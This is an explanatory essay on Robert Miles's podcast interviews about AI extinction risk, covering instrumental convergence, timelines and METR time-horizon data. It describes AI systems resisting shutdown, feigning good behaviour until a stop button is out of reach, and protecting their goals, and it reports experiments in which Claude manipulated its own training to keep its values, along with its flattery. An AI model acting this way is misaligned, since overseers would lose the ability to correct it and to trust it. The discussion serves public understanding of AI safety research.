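# Robert Miles's podcast interviews on AI risk

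## The interviews, and how public attention changed between them

Robert Miles is a British science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. He also gave at least seven long podcast interviews between January 2021 and August 2025. Three came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational AI system, to the public in November 2022, and four came after, when many more people had opinions about his subject.

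### Miles and his work

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. As an undergraduate he concluded that AI with the full range of human abilities was possible, would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He began a PhD because he assumed that working on the problem meant becoming a researcher. His PhD was in AI but did not involve neural networks, the technique behind today's systems. Around then he started appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel that explains computing, and his videos there on AI safety did well.

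Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, introduced Miles in the August 2025 episode *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* as someone who dropped out of his PhD in 2011 to concentrate on AI safety communication. Miles described a more gradual change. He found he enjoyed explaining technical ideas, then noticed that other people seemed oddly bad at it, and only slowly came to think he could make a living from it. When he started his own channel, Computerphile's viewers followed him so readily that he thinks he had a thousand subscribers before he had a thousand views.

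Spencer Greenberg (2021) asked Miles in *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* how he ran his channel, and Miles answered "pretty poorly". He wants each video to be the best one on its subject, so he works slowly and sometimes throws out a half-finished one. He can work this way because he does not rely on advertising for his income. His supporters on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, cover part of the cost, and he also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

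Miles told Shapira that he normally avoids interviews because he is "not nearly as coherent" without the chance to write, edit and cut, and that he gets nervous about saying something stupid. He can't bring himself to include a false sentence in a scripted video, even to simplify an explanation. On podcasts he thinks aloud, partly withdrawing claims as he makes them and sometimes giving answers a few minutes apart that support different conclusions. His interview remarks therefore seem to be weaker evidence of his settled opinion than statements in his videos.

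### The basic terms

In the earliest interview, *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), Miles spent much of the time defining terms. He began with the difference between narrow and general AI, which he treats as a matter of degree. Stockfish can only play chess. AlphaZero is a single algorithm that can learn chess, Go or shogi, and MuZero can also learn Atari video games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much further along the scale, and means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. Miles suggested thinking of it as a narrow system whose speciality is physical reality. A superintelligence would go further still and be far more capable than any human, or than humanity as a whole, at nearly every mental task.

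Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including research on how to do so. Miles preferred the term to an older phrase, "the control problem", which to him suggests that people could keep a superintelligence in check even if it did not want what they want. He called this a losing strategy. He argued that nobody could be confident of control, though he did not claim it was impossible, and that it would be better to build a system that wanted to help.

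He also told Byford which part of AI safety he works on. He divided the field by time, into near-term and long-term problems, and by cause, into accidents and misuse. An unsafe self-driving car is a near-term accident, while a corporation's handling of people's data falls under near-term misuse. Miles cared most about long-term accidents, because he thought nobody yet knew how to make a very powerful system do what *anyone* wanted. Until somebody did, he argued, it hardly mattered who controlled it.

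The later interviews add some jargon. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, enforced by law or treaty.

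### Seven conversations

Ben Byford released the first interview, which runs for 56 minutes, on his Machine Ethics podcast on 13 January 2021. Byford was an interested outsider who started with "What is AI?" and wanted to hear why anyone would want a general system before hearing what might go wrong with one. The hopes people attach to AGI sounded to him like science fiction, and he suspected that the idea of a runaway system depended on assuming it had some kind of survival drive. Miles answered the second doubt by explaining that an agent is anything that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it. Even a thermostat is an agent in a trivial sense, since it turns on the air conditioning if someone overheats the room.

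Greenberg's interview for Clearer Thinking followed on 23 May 2021. He told Miles early on that he was persuaded, and offered his own arguments for the same conclusion. He said that poor steering hardly matters in a car going five miles an hour but matters a great deal at 150.

Miles was then building a community around the channel, with about a hundred of his Patreon supporters on the chat platform Discord. Viewers left more questions under his videos than he could answer, so he wrote a bot named Stampy that copied the questions into the chat. Members drafted replies and voted on them, and Stampy posted a reply to YouTube once it had enough votes. Votes counted for more when they came from members whose own replies others had voted for, just as Google's early search algorithm gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. Miles fixed his own score at one to anchor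 the calculation.

Miles's interview with Michaël Trazzi, "Youtube, AI Progress and Doom", is the most important baseline because it predates the change in public attention that followed ChatGPT. Trazzi's podcast, The Inside View, released the 171-minute interview on 19 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Trazzi set up the show for people to discuss their "inside views" about existential risk from AI, meaning forecasts that start from the details of the problem rather than from similar past cases. He is not neutral on the subject. When he introduced a guest who was much less worried about the danger, he called him articulate and added that he disagreed with many of the guest's assumptions.

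In his notes for the Miles episode of The Inside View, Trazzi wrote that they discussed why Miles was "not that optimistic about humanity's survival". The longest chapter, at about 33 minutes, is titled "Avoiding Doom". Another 23 minutes are about Stampy, and there are shorter chapters on chatbots, timelines and regulation. The chapter titles show only which subjects came up. The main source for what Miles thought in 2022 is Shapira, who went back to the episode before his own interview with Miles. By his summary, Miles had said that AGI was about ten years away. The summary is secondhand and was made three years later, but Shapira put it to Miles directly, and Miles answered the follow-up question without correcting it.

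Six months after ChatGPT's release, Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar published Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023), whose title continues with the quotation "There is a good chance this kills everyone". The conversation came out on 21 May 2023 and runs two hours and two minutes. Scarfe and Duggar promote their podcast as "ridiculously technical", with a commitment to diversity of thought and an aversion to hype, and of all the hosts they seem the most likely to have pressed Miles hard. Their chapters include the physical limits on what AI could do, criticism of the communities that work on existential risk and alignment, and emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. The hosts listed a paper by Rylan Schaeffer whose title asks whether such abilities are a mirage. The chapter list does not show who argued which side.

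Futurati Podcast's *The case for taking AI Safety seriously* is undated, but it was almost certainly recorded after ChatGPT's release, because the conversation covered Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in December 2022. The hosts said it was the longest interview they had ever recorded and that they planned to cover AI safety in depth over the following months. As the episode's title suggests, they sided with Miles.

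Soroush Pour, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the AGI Show, interviewed Miles on 21 November 2023. He published the 81-minute episode, *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, on 8 March 2024 (Pour, 2024), so Miles's remarks are a few months older than the release date. Pour was mainly interested in how Miles came to the field and what advice he had for other people who want to teach or campaign. Pour noted that Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers by then.

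Shapira's interview is the latest of the seven and runs for a little over two hours. He believes that AI is likely to cause human extinction soon, puts his P(doom) at about 50%, and said outright that he and Miles were preaching to the choir. Their disagreements are about tactics and tone. Most of the hosts in the set either shared Miles's worry or were content to let him explain it, and judging by their own descriptions, none set out to prove him wrong.

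### What changed after ChatGPT

In January 2021 Miles told Byford that he often heard the objection that AGI is science fiction. He replied that this gets the logic backwards. Most predictions in science fiction fail, but every important prediction about technology that did come true sounded like science fiction beforehand, because it described machines that did not exist yet. He asked Byford to imagine telling someone fifty or a hundred years ago that everybody would carry a computer a million times more powerful than all the computers then on Earth. The argument answers a bad reason for rejecting the idea but gives no reason to accept it, and Miles acknowledged that people still have to examine the claim itself.

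Miles already had an audience by May 2021, when Greenberg was astounded that some of his videos on technical safety topics had drawn close to a million views. Miles was not surprised, and said that AI safety was the most interesting topic in the world "by a lot". His viewers were presumably people curious about computing or philosophy, rather than people who had never looked for the subject.

ChatGPT reached that person, partly because it was so easy to use. Shapira reminded his listeners that in mid-2022 GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, continued whatever text it received, so a user had to write the start of an exchange and leave a blank for the model to fill. ChatGPT replied to a plain question. When Shapira went back to the 2022 interview, he thought it sounded like "a podcast from yesterday". Miles was less struck by the distance. He did not feel that he had learned much about AI since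 then, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already shown that language models improve as they grow.

Miles and Shapira at first disagreed about how far public awareness had come by August 2025. Shapira complained that the danger had not sunk in with the average American. He said that when he tells people outside his circle that he fears imminent human extinction, they say something like "oh, you do, huh" and carry on, because they don't see it as a current event or a political topic. Miles was "a little confused" by this, since the idea seemed widespread to him. He said that when he tells strangers he makes videos about AI, they often reply, "oh, about how it's gonna kill everyone".

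Shapira argued that when people link AI with the Terminator films, they do so in what the economist Robin Hanson calls far mode, the abstract way people think about remote things, and that they see the danger as science fiction rather than as something they might face in the next few years. Miles agreed that this seemed true. He did not know how to make the danger feel more immediate to people, though he wondered whether large-scale unemployment might do it.

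The two anecdotes can be reconciled because people can have heard of the idea that AI might cause extinction without being troubled by it. Miles mentions only AI and the stranger brings up extinction, so that exchange tests whether people know the idea. Shapira brings up extinction himself and waits for alarm, which tests whether it troubles them. Together with the 2021 interview, the anecdotes suggest that science fiction has remained a frame for the subject. In 2021 Miles found people using it as a reason to dismiss him, and by 2025 strangers were offering it as small talk, possibly as a joke. That is a real change in familiarity but thin evidence of a change in belief, and it comes from whoever two AI podcasters happen to meet.

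Miles's other remarks in the same interview fit this reading better than his own anecdote does. About eight minutes later, he said that polls show many people dislike AI for many reasons, but that possible human extinction is not one of them. He expected that if a mass movement against AI appeared, most marchers would be protesting over lost jobs or lost romantic partners. Later, he said that most people were "just barely talking about this". Neither he nor Shapira named a poll or gave figures.

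A survey could settle the two men's disagreement if pollsters asked the right questions. Asking only whether people feel more worried or more excited about AI would not be enough, even if the answers showed a steep rise in worry after 2022, because someone afraid of losing a job and someone afraid of extinction would give the same answer. To test Shapira's claim, pollsters would have to ask specifically about extinction and how soon people expect it, then compare the results with answers to the same questions from before ChatGPT.

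Miles also saw a downside to the increased attention. He told Shapira that a great many people had "understood half the message". To explain why AI might be an extinction risk, he first has to convince listeners that it could become extremely powerful. Some listeners take in only that part, get excited, and work to make it happen sooner.

Since then the subject has become news. On 17 September 2026, Nilay Patel called the "spiraling debate about AI safety and regulation" the biggest story in tech. He was hosting *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, an episode of Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge, and wanted to ask his guest, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whether the industry needed to slow down "before it kills us all". Shapira's complaint that the danger does not register as a current event no longer holds for people who follow the technology press. But he was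 talking about the average American, and a technology podcast is weaker evidence of what that person notices.

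## Why he thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and how likely he thinks it is

In his 2021 interviews, Miles mostly explained why a very capable AI system with the wrong goal would be dangerous. By August 2025, he was also describing how people might end up building one and how unsure he was that they would survive it.

### Goals that leave things out

Miles gave the fullest version of the early argument to Greenberg (2021), in *AI Safety and Solutions*. It starts with an idealised agent called a utility maximiser, which has a utility function that gives every possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The agent predicts which state each available action would lead to and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest number. Miles said nothing real behaves this way, but researchers often rely on the idealisation. He told Byford that none of this requires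 consciousness.

Suppose a company's owner sets an AI system's utility function to the amount of money in the company's bank account. The owner also cares about staying alive, their family and many other things, but the function includes none of them. Money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so the system could nearly always sacrifice something else to get a little more money into the account. A more capable system can find more of these trades. Miles thinks adding protections one at a time doesn't help much, because if the designers protect the twenty things they value most, the 21st "is still fair game".

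Greenberg suggested capping the goal at a million dollars, so that the system gains nothing from a larger sum. Miles replied that a real system can't be certain what its actions will do, so it has to maximise expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, with invented figures, a plan with a 99% chance of reaching a million dollars, and otherwise yielding nothing, scores 990,000, while one with a 99.9% chance scores 999,000. No plan is certain, so no score reaches a million, and the system can always do better by making success slightly more likely. It might collect billions to be safe, or keep building machinery to check the balance again.

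Greenberg also suggested training the system to predict what people would want. Miles worried that the predictions would be worst in the situations the system ended up seeking. He described an image classifier that labeled a picture a panda with 60% confidence. After researchers added carefully chosen noise that people could not see, it labeled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. A system that searches for whatever scores highest on predicted approval will tend to find cases unlike its training examples, where a high score may mean very little. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

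Miles saw some hope of solving the problem. Byford raised an approach from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a system starts out uncertain about its goal and keeps learning from people what the goal should be. Miles said this seemed "fairly promising", but that no method was ready and a safe one would have to compete with unsafe ones. If it needed twice the computing power of an unsafe method, somebody else might build the unsafe system first.

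### Why almost any goal leads to the same behaviour

Miles doubts that people could make a system with a bad goal harmless by simply switching it off. His reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. His everyday example was money, which would probably help whether a person wants to cure cancer, win a marathon or own a good stamp collection.

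Miles expects advanced AI systems to seek resources for the same reason, and to avoid shutdown. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone a cup of tea will fail if the person presses its stop button, so it has a reason to prevent that. A cleverer robot might behave perfectly until the person could no longer reach the button. Miles also expects systems to protect their goals from change. He asked Greenberg to imagine a pill that would make a parent completely content with life, provided they killed their children. No parent would take it, because they judge that future by their current values.

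Miles argued that current habits of fixing software are a poor guide to handling advanced AI because they come from narrow systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is far better than any human at Go but cannot consider being unplugged, because that is not a move in the game. A general system reasons about the whole world, including its own off switch. Byford proposed predicting tomorrow's weather as a safe task for such a system, but Miles thought the result would probably be apocalyptic. He said that every square inch of the planet without a sensor would be a waste, and that because people are unpredictable, a system that aimed for long-run accuracy would have a reason to do something about them. He added that "we might be okay" if it aimed only to predict tomorrow's weather accurately.

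Miles admitted to Greenberg that examples like these sound silly and that a real system probably wouldn't do any of the specific things he described. His argument requires only that many harmful strategies exist and that there is no good reason to expect the system to avoid them all.

The orthogonality thesis, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014, holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. On this view, a highly intelligent system could still treat tea as worth a human life. The thesis came up when Miles talked to Scarfe and Duggar in May 2023, and the chapter list for MLST's *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (2023) pairs it with goal preservation.

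*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a post by a co-author of a philosophy paper in the journal Ratio, presents the paper's objection that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The paper argues that a system would need general intelligence to escape human control. In people, this includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, and a system that could ask this might drop a pointless goal. If "intelligence" only means skill at achieving a fixed goal, a system could have any goal, but the authors doubt that such a system would threaten humanity's existence.

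Miles's pill example suggests a reply, which is that even if a system can question its goal, it has to judge the goal by some standard, and the obvious standard is the goal it already has. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a very intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. The other part of the objection seems weaker, because a system needs to understand people and machines to stop someone pressing a button, but it doesn't need to wonder whether making tea is worthwhile.

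### The 2025 scenario

In August 2025, Shapira asked Miles which future he thought most likely. Miles described one scenario but warned that he couldn't tell whether it was the most likely or just the most coherent story. It starts with AI agents doing AI research. People supervise them less and less closely until too much is happening for anyone to follow, though the supervisors may still believe they are in charge.

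The agents then discover methods that work better than large language models and use computing power more efficiently. Most of what researchers know about making AI behave as intended concerns language models, and Miles expects much of it to become irrelevant at this point. Computing capacity will also be huge by then, so the new systems can run fast and in large numbers almost immediately. Developers prioritize speed throughout. After several generations, hardly anyone understands the systems deeply, and any assurances people had about the earlier systems' goals were weak to begin with.

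These systems want something and can solve a very wide range of problems, including how to deal with people, so Miles expects that they would probably get what they want. He guessed that they might want right answers on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. He thought it more likely that they would want some strange mixture of things that had gone along with high scores and good ratings from human evaluators during training.

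The scenario depends heavily on the change of method. If safety techniques carry over to the new systems, or if the new systems are just larger language models, people would have better assurances than Miles allows. He told Shapira that algorithms had improved slightly less since 2022 than he had expected. That is some evidence against a sudden change while humans lead the research, though it is weaker evidence about what would happen once AI agents were doing it.

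### The comparison with evolution

Miles based his guess about the systems' goals on human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people mostly care about things that used to go along with leaving descendants. He pointed out that sperm banks pay their donors. If men wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, they would pay tens of thousands of dollars to donate.

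People's indifference to their own reproductive fitness is limited evidence about what AI training will produce. Evolution could only select genes, which shape a brain indirectly, through years of growth and learning. AI training adjusts a network's internal connections directly, and developers choose the training examples, examine the results and can retrain the system.

The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope was far more optimistic than Miles. In an October 2023 debate with Shapira, Pope argued that alignment was basically already solved. Shapira was not convinced, but he said that Pope's knowledge of machine learning had made him update his position. He told Miles in 2025 that Pope and another critic, Nora Belrose, were among the few opponents who had properly engaged with the case for concern. Miles replied that he should probably engage with them more.

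Miles's case doesn't depend on training closely resembling evolution. The hosts say his Futurati Podcast conversation covered why stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, may not be much like evolution, and why that is still no reason to think people are safe. Developers control training directly, but this helps only if they can measure what they want. If they reward test scores and approval, they face the Goodhart problem Miles described in 2021, however precisely they can adjust the network.

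### How far above humans AI could go

The scenario also assumes that AI can become much more capable than people. Miles told Shapira that this seemed fairly obvious, because humanity as a whole can already do far more than any individual. He then imagined a project as large as the Apollo programme in which everyone had the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann.

The argument Miles finds most compelling is that cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, so if a less intelligent ancestor had been able to develop a technological civilization, it would have done so before humans evolved. Humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could develop one. Miles allowed for a delay of perhaps hundreds of thousands of years between a species becoming capable of civilization and developing it, which is still short compared with the millions of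 years that evolution needs for very large changes.

This is a good reason to think that humans are near the floor, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Technology may also have developed when it did because populations had grown or knowledge had accumulated, not because brains had improved.

Shapira put to Miles the argument that greater intelligence might not achieve much because people have already made the easiest discoveries. "This argument works very well in 1200," Miles said. His reply shows that the argument would have been wrong in the past, but not that it is wrong now. Scarfe and Duggar had discussed the physical limits on AI with him for about six minutes in 2023. Such limits certainly exist, but the argument depends on how far away they are, and in 2025 Miles did not think people had come close to them.

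### Successors and competition

Even if developers align one AI system, that system may then build others. Miles told Shapira that this is "the same alignment problem again", except that now an AI has to solve it. The AI would have a motive to try, since a successor with different goals might work against it, but it might not succeed. If its human designers had done a shoddy job the first time, they would have no reliable method to give it.

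Miles saw some evidence about this in current systems. He liked Claude, Anthropic's model, but its tendency to flatter made him nervous. He also said that experiments had found circumstances in which Claude deliberately tried to manipulate its own training to keep its values from changing. This supports his prediction to Greenberg four years earlier that agents would resist changes to their goals. Such resistance could help a well-aligned model stay that way, but it would make a badly aligned one harder to correct.

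Miles does not think people would be safe just because AI spared them at first. In January 2021 he gave "a fairly high probability" to one AI system getting decisively ahead of all the others, in which case the future would depend on that system's goals. In 2025 he left open whether one system would dominate or many would compete, and whether AI would wipe people out quickly or gradually push them aside.

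If many AI systems compete, Miles expects something like evolution to start again, only faster. People cannot directly edit their brains to change what they care about. If they could, Miles said, somebody would have made themselves care only about reproduction, and their descendants would have taken over and would have no art or music. A digital mind could make that kind of change, and could copy itself as soon as it had enough spare resources. A system that removed love and friendship from itself would compete slightly better, so its copies would take a growing share of the available resources.

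Robin Hanson calls the present "the dream time", because most people have far more than they need to survive, which is historically unusual. Miles borrowed the phrase and argued that a fully automated economy would end the dream time, with populations growing until resources ran short, as Thomas Malthus predicted. He thought that an aligned superintelligence could prevent this and support very large numbers of happy people, but that somebody would have to aim for that outcome.

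Hanson also expects competition to continue, but he is much less troubled by where it leads. Info-Tech's podcast episode with Hanson, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, presents his view that people should think of AI as their descendants. Yet in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira gave Hanson's P(doom) as under 1%. The first episode's title and the low figure are compatible if Hanson does not count replacement by AI descendants as doom. If so, he and Miles may expect fairly similar futures and disagree mainly about whether those futures would be worth having.

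Miles said that he didn't understand the idea of a worthy successor "at all". But competition might not remove everything people value. Curiosity and cooperation might survive because they help groups grow, though it is harder to see why music would.

### How likely he thinks it is

When Shapira asked for his P(doom) in August 2025, Miles said he didn't know. He thought anyone below 10% or above 90% was overconfident, and that any number in between was "plausibly defensible". Shapira suggested that Miles was really above 50%. Miles began his answer with "yeah" but went straight on to how uncertain he was, so his reply is weak evidence that his estimate is above 50%.

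Most of his uncertainty is about how people will respond. He described his views on the technical side as "relatively well informed" and fairly stable, but his view of politics swings with his blood sugar, his sleep and how much time he has spent on X. He was fairly confident that humanity would be "totally fine" if it made all the right choices, and equally confident of disaster if it ignored the problem completely, but he didn't know which it would do. Estimates of the risk also change the risk, because if everybody thought it was 99%, they would act, and it would no longer be 99%.

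The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. The assumed risk is 90% if people ignore the problem, 50% if they continue with roughly the present amount of safety work, and 5% if they make a serious effort. The two sets of weights are different guesses about how likely people are to respond in each of these ways.

| Response | Risk | Pessimistic weight | Adds | Optimistic weight | Adds |
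|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the problem | 90% | 30% | 27 points | 10% | 9 points |
| Business as usual | 50% | 50% | 25 points | 30% | 15 points |
| Serious effort | 5% | 20% | 1 point | 60% | 3 points |
| Overall risk | | | 53% | | 27% |

The overall risk falls from 53% to 27% even though the technology is the same. Someone with Miles's technical views could therefore move between these figures after a week of bad news. A critic like Pope would dispute the risk column. If alignment is mostly solved, the 90% and the 50% are both far too high, and people's response matters much less.

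For the same reason, Miles rejects the word "doomed", which he takes to mean "inescapable peril". He told Shapira that the danger was "very escapable" as long as people actually escaped it. When Shapira talked about a sinking ship, Miles replied that the iceberg was still ahead and there was time to steer, though not much.

### Bridges and skyscrapers

Miles also thinks arguing over the exact percentage is a mistake. He asked Shapira to imagine a skyscraper's engineers debating whether it had an 80% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, or only 2% or 3%. Nobody would let them build it and find out. With a bridge or a new aircraft, he said, the only acceptable debate is over "how many nines" follow the decimal point in a chance of safety that is already above 99%.

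He expects engineers to have a model in which the structure is safe and to have checked its assumptions and logic carefully, but he doesn't expect them to be certain. Any remaining risk should come from the possibility that the model is wrong. He thinks AI developers have nothing like this. He had made the same complaint in 2021, telling Greenberg that there was no strong technical story for why current methods would produce systems that reliably do what people want.

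The bridge comparison is persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so even an estimate in the low single digits is hardly reassuring. The comparison is less helpful for deciding what standard AI should meet, because bridge engineers have well-tested physics and a long record of past failures to learn from, while nobody has built a superintelligence. Shapira asked about a risk of one in 10,000, which he thought would justify having some people work on the problem while most others got on with their lives. Miles didn't know what level would be acceptable, or what the standard was for bridges.

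Not building advanced AI would also mean giving up its potential benefits. Miles told Byford in 2021 that an aligned superintelligence could make climate change fairly easy to solve and could probably end poverty. That is far more than any single bridge could do, and it might justify accepting more risk than engineers usually do, but somebody would still need a credible estimate of the risk.

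## When he expects human-level AI, and whether a warning would come first

How long people have to produce such an estimate depends on when AGI arrives. By Shapira's account, Miles said on The Inside View in August 2022 that it was about ten years away, or around 2032. In August 2025, Shapira asked him whether the answer was now seven years. Miles said seven was plausible but at the high end of his range, and that less than seven seemed more likely than more. He added that it depended on how people define AGI.

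Seven years from August 2025 is also August 2032, so if Miles had agreed with that figure, his forecast would not have moved. His middle estimate was somewhat earlier, but he didn't say by how much. He said he had come down since 2022, "but not enormously". If his middle estimate was five years, for example, he had brought the date forward by two years, to 2030.

### Why the path seemed clear to him

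Miles revised his forecast so little because he thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already provided the important evidence. He remembered the improvement from larger models as a straight line on a log-log graph, which means that every tenfold increase in scale cuts a model's errors by the same proportion. He expected scaling to keep working for a while, and he thought it accounted for most of what had happened since.

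Miles's expectation proved much more accurate than Robin Hanson's from the same period. Shapira recalled that Hanson had not expected AI's yearly revenue to pass a billion dollars, and had later admitted he was wrong.

But a smooth trend in errors doesn't show when a model will gain a particular skill. Schaeffer's paper, which came up on Machine Learning Street Talk in 2023, argued that apparently sudden abilities can be an artefact of the metric. If a model gets no credit for a long sum until every digit is right, steady progress on the digits will look like a jump. To predict a date from the trend, Miles also needed some idea of how good a model must be to count as AGI, and he didn't give Shapira one.

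AI progress also comes from reinforcement learning, not just scale. The method, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The method works best where software can check the answers, so these gains may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

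### A month without checking in

Shapira asked Miles whether he expected "FOOM", meaning AI improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Miles said an AI system that could do all of an AI researcher's job would be enough for this, because large communities of them could then work together. He didn't know how much faster research would go and hadn't looked into the models used to predict it.

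Miles saw this as a matter of degree. A person who checks an AI system's code every two minutes slows the work down, but less so the longer the system can run between checks. His example of "a different scale of thing" was a system that could do a researcher's work for a month before checking in, because a month is long enough for an entire research project. He didn't say that such a system would be AGI, but it would start the automated research in his catastrophe scenario.

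METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a measure close to this one and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates task length to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

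When Miles spoke to Shapira, OpenAI had just released GPT-5. Its 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

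A working month is about 160 hours, roughly six times 27 hours. Reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months. If the trend holds, METR's measure will reach a working month in about August 2027, two years after the interview.

The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and so move the August 2027 date by about four months either way.

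A doubling may also mean different things at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to thirty minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This does little to undermine the recent trend, since the best models had passed thirty minutes by August 2025, but it is a reason for caution about tasks much longer than those METR has tested.

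Even people close to the data have struggled to predict the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the previous best. By March Cotra thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though the harder tasks make the comparison rough. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a single new model can easily make the trend look faster or slower than it is.

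### Test tasks and real research

The nine-month figure makes the AI systems look more capable than they are, because it requires only a 50% chance of success and comes from tasks with checkable answers.

Nobody would leave a researcher alone for a month if half their projects failed without warning. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon a lot. According to tdo, GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio applied to the latest models, their 80% horizon would be about five hours.

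Research also involves judgment about what is worth doing, and current models are weaker at this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models some of its staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

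In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A second post in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", made the intern sound less dependable. In October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlighted that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

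The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these show that forecasters have relied too heavily on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's results with an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate of about twelve minutes for OpenAI's real work.

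The table shows how long it would take to reach 160 hours from each of these starting points if horizons doubled every 3.6 months from November 2026. It uses three hours for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings needed | Months | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 2.6 | 9 | August 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success, using GPT-5's ratio | 5 hours | 5.0 | 18 | May 2028 |
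| OpenAI's own tasks, 46% success | 3 hours | 5.7 | 21 | August 2028 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success, from Naam | 12 minutes | 9.6 | 35 | October 2029 |

Every row reaches a one-month horizon before August 2032, so the starting point matters less than whether horizons on real work are doubling as fast as the ones METR measures. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly. If they doubled only once a year, the three-hour horizon would reach a month in 2032 and the twelve-minute horizon in 2036. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look less capable than they are.

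Research may speed up well before AI systems can work alone for a month. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By his summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. That fits Miles's view that there is no sharp threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

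Many AI researchers have expected a much longer wait. In large surveys, their median dates for machines that do every task better than human workers have fallen around the middle of the century. That milestone is stricter than doing a month of AI research, and probably stricter than what Miles meant by AGI, so the gap between the dates exaggerates the disagreement. Still, it is hard to explain the whole gap by definitions. On the evidence since August 2025, Miles's leaning toward less than seven years looks reasonable, but it depends on AI's judgment improving along with its coding.

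### Whether a warning would come in time

A short timeline would be less worrying if a smaller accident first made governments act. Shapira told Miles that he almost wished AI would start behaving like a computer virus, because people would then learn that they couldn't count on an off button and might have to fight an AI system that kept getting better at fighting back.

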